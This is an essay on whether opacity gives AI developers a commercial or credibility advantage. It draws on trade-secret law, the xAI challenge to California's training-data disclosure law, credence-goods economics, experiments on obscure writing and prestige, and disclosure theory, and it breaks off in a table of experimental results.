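# How opacity can serve as a commercial and credibility asset for AI developers

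## What opacity is and what would make it an asset

Opacity is any condition in which an outsider cannot tell how a system works or how good it is. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot fully explain why those programs produce the outputs they do, and they keep much of what they can explain secret. Opacity can benefit a company, although critics mostly treat it as a defect in AI. People sometimes trust, admire or pay more for things they cannot inspect, and a company can also gain when rivals cannot copy its methods or when someone bringing a claim against it cannot prove what it did. If any of this holds for AI developers, opacity is worth money to them and they have a reason not to reduce it.

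### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper, *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine-learning systems to deliberate secrecy, the audience's lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, is an example of a product with all three.

OpenAI keeps the details of its training data secret, so outsiders know only the broad categories. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for European regulators and the public, describes the data by type and quantity. A separate page for California, OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers the company's systems in general. It lists publicly available data, data from partner companies, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic (artificially generated) data,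 and puts the scale at trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A novelist can't learn from that page whether OpenAI used a particular book, though no technical barrier prevents a fuller answer. Frank Pasquale found the same pattern in finance and internet search. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws on his work and classes this kind of opacity as the simplest, because it comes from the operators' choice to conceal information, not from the system's complexity.

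Opacity that comes from a lack of technical knowledge depends on the reader. If OpenAI published the code that runs GPT-6 Astra, an engineer would learn a lot from it, but a customer who cannot read code would learn nothing.

The engineer would then face the problem of scale. A language model turns text into numbers and combines them, layer after layer, with other numbers called weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small automatic corrections, and no engineer picks them. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, puts leading models at hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Reading the first hundred billion at one per second would take more than three thousand years. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that sheer numbers can prevent even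 people who are competent, in principle, to understand the machine from doing so. Reading every weight would not solve the problem either, because the system has formed its own patterns from the data and a single weight does not correspond to a fact or rule that a reader could look up. As Tran writes, even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output.

Inscrutability is opacity that comes from the system itself, so that even its makers cannot fully explain its outputs. Secrecy is opacity the developer chooses by withholding something it knows. Neither term quite describes opacity that comes from the audience's lack of knowledge, because the developer has hidden nothing and an expert could understand the system, but a developer can still profit from it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) instead separates "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard"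 opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and adds a "deep" kind, which concerns what a body of data might reveal once someone applies new methods or adds more data. Burrell's scheme is more useful for a question about money, because it separates opacity that a developer could end by publishing from opacity that it could not.

### Interpretability is not transparency

Interpretability and transparency both reduce opacity, and people often confuse them. Interpretability is research that tries to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Transparency is a developer's disclosure of facts about its models, data, methods, tests and use.

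Secrecy about a model and difficulty understanding it can each occur without the other. A developer could publish every data source and the weights and still have no idea why its model gave a particular answer, while another could trace that answer step by step and publish nothing. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe that many deep-learning systems are hard to take apart, so people reason about them only from their inputs and outputs. They also find little agreement on which kinds of access (to data, to weights, to the model itself) an outsider would need to understand one.

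The difference matters commercially. A developer that succeeds in interpretability but keeps the results private remains as secretive as before, and may become more so because it has more worth hiding. A developer might therefore welcome interpretability and resist transparency, or the reverse.

Neither activity establishes how good the model is. People can test that directly, much as a buyer can time a car around a track without opening the bonnet. Capability disclosure is a developer's public account of what its models can and cannot do, including models it has not released. A company can be frank or evasive about capabilities regardless of how well it understands the mechanism.

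### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows; clothes as a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying; and wine as an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, a product or service that stays opaque after purchase because the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after using it.

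In car repair, the standard example, the driver can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screwdriver. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways this can go wrong. The mechanic may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). Which of these a dishonest mechanic picks depends on what the customer cannot see. If the customer never sees the work but pays only if the car runs, overcharging is more profitable than overtreatment, because the mechanic collects the high price without bearing the cost of the big repair. If the customer asks for the replaced parts back, overcharging stops working, and the mechanic turns to unnecessary repairs whenever those earn more.

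The sums involved are considerable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. The Swiss comparison is more telling because doctors can judge the advice they are given. It is still only suggestive, since doctors may also differ from their patients in health and habits.

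Language models are only sometimes credence goods, meaning goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A programmer who asks for a short script can run it to see whether it works, but somebody who asks for a reading of a contract may never learn whether the answer was any good. A business that pays for a developer's most expensive model gets the work done, but it doesn't know whether the cheaper model would have sufficed unless it tries that one too.

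Sellers of credence goods do not always gain from the buyer's ignorance, because buyers know they are ignorant and some of them stay away. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments on such markets with human participants and with language models in the roles of expert and customer. Even under a liability rule, which held the expert responsible for inadequate treatment, human experts lost sales because roughly 20% of the human customers declined to approach them. When models played both roles in one-off dealings, the market worked only under liability, and without such a rule human markets did much better than the models' markets. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show in theory that competition can keep experts honest, provided that customers are alike, that it makes no sense to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and that customers can either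 verify the work or hold the expert liable for inadequate treatment. Sellers then have an incentive to post prices that remove the temptation to cheat. A garage that earns the same margin on a small repair as on a large one has no reason to recommend the wrong one. So the buyer's inability to judge quality may enrich a seller or lose it customers, depending on the rules around the sale.

### Information that is valuable because it is secret

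A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its owner keeps it secret. Under the US federal definition in GovInfo's *Title 18*, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and its economic value must come from the fact that others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. The statute counts theft, bribery and espionage as improper means, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. A trade secret is therefore weaker than a patent against a competitor who can reach the same result independently. AI companies still rely on trade secrets, partly because, as lawyers told Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, other intellectual-property protection for AI technology is limited.

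Something can be a trade secret even if nobody understands it. A model's weights can plausibly qualify, and they would be worth stealing even though neither the owner nor the thief could explain what is in them, because the thief could still run the model. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for specific "nuts and bolts", such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, which give rivals less to copy.

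### The test: better off than if the same product were open

The rest of the argument depends on the second half of the legal definition, which requires that the information be valuable because it is secret, not just valuable and secret.

The same holds for opacity in general. It is an asset only if the developer does better than it would if people understood the same product, or if the developer disclosed the facts about it. Its value is the difference between how the developer did and how it would have done otherwise. A successful firm's opacity does not prove that opacity helped, since unsuccessful firms keep secrets too. The firm may have succeeded because of talent, money or computing power, and might have done as well or better without it.

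Tran makes the inference that this test rules out. Tran reports that openly released models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks, and takes the gap as a sign of "the market value of restricted access". But the richest developers may simply be both ahead and closed, or being ahead may lead a company to restrict access. The gap would look the same in either case. Showing that restricted access produced the lead, or the profit, would require knowing how the same developers would have fared had they released their models openly. Experiments that show people the same product with and without an explanation come closer to that comparison, as do laws that force disclosure on firms that would not have chosen it.

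California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. The company said in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This implies that the datasets would be worth less if they were public, and a judge asked for evidence of that.

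In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data transparency law while xAI's case against it went on. According to a report on the order by PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter competitively, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusual in size or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later.

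The ruling shows that xAI had not demonstrated the value of its secrecy, not that the secrecy has no value. Hattingh thinks it reasonable to assume that xAI has some valuable secrets about how to use training data, and doubts only that a high-level summary would reveal them. We can't learn much from the companies that complied, either. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions, well short of the details that companies regard as competitively sensitive. No developer has yet had to find out how much publishing those details would harm its business.

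### Who is kept in the dark

The parties to the xAI case also disagreed about whose ignorance mattered. A developer has at least six audiences: customers, investors, rivals, courts, regulators and the wider public. A secret that helps the developer with one of them may hurt it with another.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) puts the company's version plainly. Consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about datasets; competitors have both the skill and the motive to exploit them. If that is right, secrecy about data costs xAI almost nothing with customers and protects it from rivals, which would make it an asset on any accounting. The judge did not accept the first half. He found, PPC Land reports, that it strained credulity to suppose no consumer could use such information to compare models. The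 Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which presents the free-speech organisation's brief to the appeals court, takes California's side on this: the public needs the information in order to choose as consumers and as citizens. Hattingh gives concrete uses. The dates of the data show where a model's answers may be stale, and the sources help outsiders judge whether test questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the scores that customers rely on.

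These arguments concern what customers could do with the facts. Neither side documented whether customers would pay more or less for a model that came with those facts.

Hall and colleagues list other audiences with a stake: copyright holders who want notice and payment, people whose bail or medical care depends partly on a model's output, and regulators who want to prevent harm without stifling competition. A copyright holder who cannot establish what a developer copied has a weaker case in court, so secrecy helps developers against lawsuits as well as rivals. Investors may want to know that a company's lead will last, and secrecy protects that lead but makes it harder to check. A developer can also disclose information to one audience and withhold it from the rest. Hattingh suggests that confidential disclosure to regulators might meet part of the public's interest. The developer would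 then keep its secrets from rivals but give up some of its freedom from oversight.

### Benefiting from opacity without intending it

The test doesn't depend on motive, so a developer can profit from opacity it never sought. Neural networks, for example, were hard to understand from the start, and no company made them so to impress customers. A company may also withhold details of a model for fear of misuse and find that this hampers competitors too. And a company can deliberately cultivate mystery without benefiting from it.

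Tran describes opacity as "deliberately cultivated" by states and companies, and points to developers that present restricted release as a safety measure. Developers do present it this way, but worry about misuse would explain that just as well as worry about imitators, and most developers probably have both worries. Establishing intention requires internal documents, budgets, or statements made when something was at stake. xAI made such a statement in its motion, telling a federal court that it guards information about its datasets because unusual data gives it a competitive advantage. This is good evidence of why xAI keeps the secret, but it doesn't show how much the secret is worth.

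## How being hard to understand affects an expert's standing

xAI's case concerned rivals, who might copy what they could see. Opacity could also pay with the people a developer wants to impress, if they think more highly of an expert they cannot follow. The most direct evidence comes from academic writing, where researchers have been comparing hard and easy versions of the same text since the late 1970s. Their results conflict.

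### The guru effect

Readers normally count obscurity against a writer, but the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber noticed that some writers escape this penalty. In *The Guru Effect* (2010; published in French as *L'Effet-Gourou*, 2009), he tried to explain why readers so often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

Sperber's explanation starts with trust. People believe much of what they hear because of who said it, without being able to check it. Once they trust a source, they tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Sperber imagines a patient who expects to recover in three or four days but takes a week. If the patient trusts his doctor, he credits the treatment, but if he already doubted her, he takes the slow recovery as evidence against her.

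Listeners expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it. If a stranger is confusing, they lower their expectations and soon stop trying, but if they trust the speaker, they assume that a remark that is harder to understand also says more. They are often right. For example, a child who hears from her teacher that cucumbers are 95% water believes it even though she cannot see how a solid thing could be mostly liquid, and she takes her puzzlement as a sign that there is something to learn.

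The child will probably understand cucumbers in the end, but a reader of Heidegger may never reach a clear interpretation. That reader can conclude either that the author had no good reason to be obscure or that the thought was too deep for plain words. A reader who already trusts the author rejects the first conclusion almost automatically. Sperber sees no mistake so far, since an author's recognised merit justifies a generous reading of a hard passage. The mistake comes when the reader treats the generous reading as fresh evidence of merit and trusts the author more, even though the reading was itself a product of that trust.

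Groups make this worse, because one reader's admiration gives the next a reason to trust the author. Sperber argues that "a runaway phenomenon of overappreciation" may follow. If ten people admire a philosopher because they could not follow him, an eleventh sees ten endorsements and cannot tell that none rests on an independent judgement of the work.

Sperber proposed this explanation but did not test it. The habit he describes is hard to give up because it is mostly useful. As the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2014) points out, a learner who insists on understanding every word before going on will not get far, so it makes sense to set the obscure parts aside for later. But giving obscure passages the benefit of the doubt also leaves the learner open to exploitation by anyone who passes for an expert.

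### Harder prose and academic prestige

The best-known story about impressive nonsense predates Sperber's theory. A distinguished-looking actor with an invented biography lectured three times as "Dr. Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. His 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. He gave them an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, with half an hour for discussion. None of them realised it was nonsense, and in questionnaires they described the lecture as clear and stimulating.

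Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, drew the Dr. Fox hypothesis from this: an unintelligible communication from a legitimate source in the recipient's own field raises the recipient's opinion of the author's competence. Armstrong's explanation, which differs from Sperber's, is that people who have sat through something incomprehensible want to justify the time they spent, so they decide it must have been at a high level.

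The lecture is poor evidence for the hypothesis. Listeners who call a talk clear believe they understood it, and the story includes no comparison audience that heard a sensible talk from the same man. Armstrong ran two better tests, both on writing.

Armstrong compared the prestige of ten management journals, as rated by 20 academics, with their scores on a standard readability measure, which depends only on the length of sentences and words. Journals that were harder to read tended to have more prestige. The correlation was 0.67, which he rounds to 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But ten journals is a small sample, and the result depends heavily on two of them. *Administrative Science Quarterly* was both the hardest to read and the most prestigious, while *Supervisory Management* was the easiest and the least prestigious. Without *Supervisory Management*, the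 correlation in Armstrong's published figures falls to about 0.48, and without both journals it falls to about 0.21. Armstrong also recognised that prestigious journals may deal with harder subjects.

His second test dealt with that problem by holding the content constant. He rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers with shorter sentences and simpler words. For two of them he also wrote a harder version. He asked academics at three business schools to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7, without telling them who had written it. Thirty-two replied, and most had refereed for journals.

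| Source of the passage | Easy version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy versions scored lower than the rest, and the difference was statistically significant. But the harder versions did slightly worse than the originals, so the experiment does not support writing as obscurely as possible. The easy versions were also much simpler than anything in the journals, so the raters may instead have marked them down for not sounding like research. Armstrong did the rewriting himself, knowing what his hypothesis predicted, and relied on his own judgement that he had preserved the content.

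Hartley, Trueman and Meadows objected in 1988 that the evidence for a link between difficulty and prestige was weak. Armstrong's hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between readability and prestige, because easier journals should have less prestige. When they averaged the journal comparisons from several fields, giving larger samples more weight, the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. They wanted better measures before further research. Armstrong (1989), in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, replied that sampling error was one of the least important reasons for the differences between samples, so each sample should count equally. Equal weighting gives a correlation of −0.24. He also combined the significance tests from five studies and got a result in his favour, but only on a one-sided test and only after adding his critics' data. Even at −0.24, readability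 would account for only about 6% of the variation in prestige.

Armstrong's more useful reply was to revise the hypothesis. He now proposed that difficulty adds prestige only up to a threshold. One reason he gave was that very simple writing doesn't look like science to its readers. The threshold fits the results from his four passages, but he already had those results when he proposed it. It would also explain why comparisons among journals that are all fairly hard to read show so little effect. He also cited Tracy and Lee in support, who had extended the passage test to MBA students and found that they, too, rated harder passages as more competent.

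### A meaningless equation

Academics can prefer prose that sounds like research without being confused by it. Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) came closer to testing the effect of confusion itself. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that people there were too much in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree, and paid them 50 cents each to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. One described food sharing among the Meriam, a people of the Torres Strait, and the other described how a prison record affects black and white job seekers.

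For each participant, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence containing an equation, presented as a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". Eriksson had taken the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, ratings fell by 1.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from no effect. The 16 with medical degrees were too few to say much about. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, were at least as impressed by the equation as those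 who had read 10 to 100.

Eriksson compares this with a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the added neuroscience, but neuroscience experts did not.

Eriksson did not establish why the type of degree mattered, and people with science degrees may differ from the rest in more than their mathematical training. The average gain was also small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. Some readers may have taken the sentence to mean that the researchers had done extra work, which would have deserved some credit if it were true.

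### When long words backfire

Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) tested this tactic in five experiments with Stanford students as readers and concluded that it backfires.

In the first experiment, 71 students acted as an admissions committee. Each read an extract from an application to study English literature, either in its original form or with longer words. For the most extreme version, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A milder version had a third of those replacements. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to +7 (a confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the milder version −0.17 and the extreme version −2.1.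 Longer words did not raise the ratings of either weak or strong essays.

Swapping in words from a thesaurus can mangle a text, so the second experiment used two published translations of the same paragraph of Descartes, one harder to read than the other. Thirty-nine students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Those who knew the author was Descartes gave him 6.5 for the easier translation and 5.6 for the harder one. Those who weren't given a name rated the author 4.7 for the easier translation and 4.0 for the harder one.

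The third experiment reversed the procedure of the first. Oppenheimer again used a mechanical rule, this time to replace the long words in a wordy sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. The 85 readers rated the simplified version's author at 4.80 and the original's author at 4.26, although the wordy version was now the unaltered one.

Oppenheimer's explanation is fluency, the ease with which a reader gets through a text. People find it difficult to judge a stranger's intelligence, so they go partly by how easily the stranger's text reads. If so, anything that slows them down should lower the rating, and in the fourth experiment an ugly italic font lowered it from 4.50 to 4.04. The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Oppenheimer printed an essay on a machine that was running out of toner, and the 27 readers rated the writer's intelligence higher when the copy was faint (5.0)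 than when it was clear (4.0). He argues that they could see the printer was at fault and overcorrected for it.

Oppenheimer overstates the evidence when he calls the harm from needless complexity "extremely robust". If difficulty had no effect, gaps as large as those in the second, third and fourth experiments would still appear about 6%, 5% and 10% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. But the effect ran in the same direction in all of the first four experiments. Oppenheimer also acknowledges that his readers were able and motivated enough to get through the vocabulary to the meaning, that experts might take plain language as the mark of an outsider, and that a long word is sometimes the right one.

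### What the reader blames for the difficulty

Sperber's theory suggests that trust could reconcile these findings, because readers forgive difficulty in Descartes that they would not forgive in a stranger. But the second experiment counts against trust as a complete explanation. Descartes's name raised the ratings of both translations by more than a point and a half, but students still rated the harder one lower, by at least as much with his name on it as without. His reputation might have made difficulty an advantage if the students had been unable to understand the passage at all, which is the situation Sperber describes.

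Readers' skill explains more of the difference between these results, but not all of it. Most of Eriksson's humanities graduates presumably could not tell whether the equation meant anything, while readers with more mathematical training had a better chance of seeing that it did not. Oppenheimer's students could work out what the long words meant and see that they added nothing. But Armstrong's academics rated the easier versions lower even though they were experts reading in their own field.

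The effect of difficulty probably depends most on what readers blame for it. They blame the writer of an overwritten admissions essay because they can easily imagine a plainer version, but few people can imagine a plainer version of an equation, so they are more likely to blame the subject or themselves. Readers of the faint copy blamed the printer. Difficulty should then help an expert most when the audience trusts the source, cannot check the content, and has no reason to think that a simpler version exists. This conjecture fits the results, but none of these experiments varied all three conditions together. They also measured different things, since Armstrong and Eriksson asked about the quality of research and Oppenheimer asked mainly about the intelligence of the writer.

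If the conjecture is right, an inscrutable model should raise an AI developer's standing more than jargon does. Nobody can give a simple explanation of a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so a customer who doesn't understand it can't blame poor writing. A customer confused by a product page can easily compare it with a clearer one and see that the writing is at fault. Engineers should be harder to impress than other customers, at least where they can test the developer's claims.

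### Why professions leave some knowledge unwritten

The readers in these experiments judged a page or so of writing by a stranger, whereas a profession has to keep its standing for generations against competitors who want its work. Sociologists have argued that this requires knowledge that can be partly explained but is not fully written down.

The argument goes back to Jamous and Peloille, who studied the reform of French university hospitals and published their theory in 1970. They divided the knowledge in any job into two parts. The technical part is what people can state as rules and teach to others. The indeterminate part can't be reduced to rules, and people credit it to the practitioner's own experience and judgement. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with prescribing. A doctor who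 follows a protocol uses technical knowledge, while choosing drugs for a frail old patient with several illnesses takes judgement. Jamous and Peloille thought that professions differed from other occupations in their high ratio of indeterminate to technical knowledge.

A profession is in the strongest position when it presents its work as a combination of rules and judgement. If it explains its work entirely as rules, others can learn the rules and take over the work or supervise it. It can protect itself by stressing judgement that only its members possess. But Traynor, Boland and Buus (2010) explain in *Autonomy, evidence and intuition* that if a profession relies on judgement alone, another group can claim judgement just as good, and there is no rule to settle the dispute. Kroezen and colleagues add that the public stops believing claims that are too vague.

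Andrew Abbott's 1988 book on the professions argues that only abstract knowledge lets a profession redefine its problems, defend them against outsiders and take over new ones. In the same passage, quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he notes that any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians do, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents do. Abstract knowledge need not be obscure, and outsiders can often study the theory from books. It helps a profession because its members can say which cases the theory covers, which a list of procedures does not allow.

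Kroezen and colleagues studied a dispute in the Netherlands over whether nurses should have the right to prescribe medicines. They interviewed 13 of the organisations involved and analysed 34 documents. The nurses argued that prescribing was an everyday task they already performed, though illegally, and that they had the expertise for it. The doctors first replied that prescribing required medical knowledge and belonged to them alone. Later they conceded that nurses could prescribe in routine cases, which would bring little status. The law as it stood in 2013 came close to that second position for ordinary registered nurses. Certain groups of them were to prescribe a limited range of drugs, under protocols, after a doctor had made the diagnosis. Doctors would therefore give up only the work that could be reduced to rules. Kroezen and colleagues do not assess whether the doctors' arguments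 brought about this result, and the government had its own reasons for moving work from doctors to nurses.

The theory also predicts that elites will defend judgement, while lower-status groups will favour explicit written rules, which give them a way to prove themselves. Traynor (2009), in *Indeterminacy and technicality revisited*, finds this pattern in the reception of evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on research findings and guidelines. A relatively low-status medical speciality promoted it first, and nursing took to it more readily than medicine did, although both professions complained that it missed the subtleties of clinical judgement.

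Critics have long complained, fairly, that Jamous and Peloille's theory fails to separate what professionals do from what they say about it. A surgeon's judgement may really escape rules, in which case patients are right to pay for it and the surgeon has hidden nothing. Or the surgeon may be able to write the rules down but choose not to, which protects the surgeon's income. The two cases would look the same to an outsider, and interviews and policy papers mostly record what professionals say about their work.

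Pressure to disclose doesn't necessarily end this ambiguity. *'It's complicated'* (Alvehus, Avnoon and Oliver, 2021) describes "opaque transparency", in which professionals supply the figures that managers and clients ask for without making the work much easier to judge. A consultancy can report its billable hours, for example, but staff underreport and manipulate the totals, and even accurate totals would not show how good the advice was. Professionals also influence which measures an organisation uses and how it interprets them. An AI developer that chose its own tests and published the scores would have a similar advantage.

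### Legalese

Outsiders accuse lawyers of deliberate obscurity more often than any other profession. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson studied where the obscurity comes from. They focused on centre-embedding, or putting one clause in the middle of another, as in "Any person who takes property, where property includes money, from a dwelling commits burglary." The reader must remember the first half while reading the interruption. In 59 million words of text, they found such complex structures far more often in laws than in six other kinds of English.

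MIT researchers tested two explanations for why laws are written in a convoluted style. Under the copy-and-edit hypothesis, lawyers write a simple draft, think of exceptions later and insert them into the existing sentences. Under the magic spell hypothesis, the style signals that the text has authority, much as rhyme and archaic words mark a spell. The 280 participants were not lawyers. According to MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style*, about 200 of them wrote laws against crimes such as burglary and drunk driving, and stories about those crimes. Half had to add information after finishing a first draft.

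In an experiment by Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, participants used centre-embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another, in 48.1% of sentences when writing laws and 5.8% when writing stories. Editing a draft made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, about 80 people wrote laws and also explained them to foreign visitors, and centre-embedding appeared in 54.6% of sentences in the laws and 25.7% in the explanations. The researchers concluded that the results supported the "magic spell" hypothesis, which holds that laws are written in a convoluted style to signal their authority.

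Ken Adams, who writes about and teaches contract drafting, rejects that conclusion in *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is* (Adams on Contract Drafting). He argues first that laws need more constrained prose than stories and explanations because they regulate conduct and allocate risk. The second experiment partly meets this objection, because an explanation of a law covers the same ground as the law, and the gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 29. Adams's other objection is harder to answer. People have seen turgid legal prose all their lives, so the participants may have copied what they thought a law should look like, without meaning to cast a spell. Gibson himself told MIT News something similar, that people seem to know an "implicit rule that this is how laws should sound".

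Neither explanation directly addresses whether legalese benefits the people who write it, because the experiments measured how people write. Testing whether convoluted laws command more respect would require giving readers the same law in two styles and seeing which they obeyed or deferred to. The nearest evidence suggests that they don't. In a 2023 study by the same three researchers, lawyers tended to prefer plain-English versions of legal documents and rated them just as enforceable as the traditional ones. Adams considers that study badly designed too. He attributes legalese to organisations copying old contracts and resisting changes to them, in which case it could survive for centuries even if it didn't impress readers.

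## What complexity and silence do to prices

Legalese may survive without benefiting anyone, but opacity is an asset only if it brings in money. Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that it can. Buyers who cannot judge a product's quality can still see that the seller has chosen not to disclose it, and they can lower their offers.

### Why silence should not pay

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers will assume the worst about a seller who stays silent when it could prove its quality. Suppose that a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. Every seller knows its own number and can prove it for free, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect the average and offer 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by disclosing, so they do. Buyers then realize that a silent seller has a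 1, 2 or 3, and they offer 2. Sellers with a 3 now disclose too, and the offer to silent sellers falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, so buyers correctly conclude that a silent seller has a 1.

Economists call this chain "unravelling". It makes secrecy unprofitable without any law, but only under the conditions just listed, any of which can fail.

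Disclosure may be expensive. If proof costs 0.6, a seller whose product is worth 2 stays silent, because disclosing would raise its price by only 0.5, from 1.5 to 2. Sellers with a 3 still disclose, because they gain a full point. The chain of disclosure therefore stops one step early, and sellers with a 1 get half a point more than their product is worth. Disclosure can also hurt a seller by helping its rivals. xAI told a court that describing its datasets would do this, and a company that believes this has a reason to stay silent even if its product is excellent.

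Buyers may also be unable to verify what sellers tell them. A seller whose quality is 1 can then claim it is 5, so buyers ignore all such claims, and a seller whose quality really is 5 gains nothing by making one.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed what happens when buyers cannot be sure that a seller has anything to disclose. Suppose 20 of 100 sellers have never measured their quality, and the other 80 are divided evenly among the five quality levels. If informed sellers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, buyers face 52 silent sellers: the 20 who don't know their quality, which averages 3, plus 16 with a 1 and 16 with a 2. Their average quality is just under 2.1. A seller with a 2 therefore does slightly better by staying silent than by disclosing, so the chain of disclosure stops there, even though disclosure is free and buyers reason perfectly.

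Sellers can also choose to be ignorant. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes theoretical work on firms that avoid collecting data about their products so that nobody can later demand the results. In another model, a firm withholds good news because buyers used to hearing from it would be more suspicious of its silence when the news was bad.

Finally, buyers may not be suspicious enough. Unravelling happens only if they ask why a seller has said nothing and realise that the answer depends partly on other sellers' choices.

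### An experiment with secret numbers

Disclosure in real markets is often incomplete. Jin and colleagues mention restaurants that did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and universities that publicised only the rankings in which they did well. Film studios sometimes release films without showing them to critics first. These films tend to be worse, and a 2012 study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo suggests that audiences do not fully allow for this. But a restaurant could have several reasons for not posting its grade, so Jin and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2021, that removed other obstacles to disclosure to isolate the buyers' reasoning.

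The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher it was. Everyone knew these rules and knew that the sender had seen the number, so receivers could tell that a blank message was a choice to withhold it.

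Some participants learned the true number after every round and others learned nothing. The table compares two groups whose members switched randomly between sender and receiver.

| | No feedback | Feedback after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 92.6% | 95.6% |
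| Senders who reported a 5 | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess when the sender was silent | 2.28 | 1.90 |

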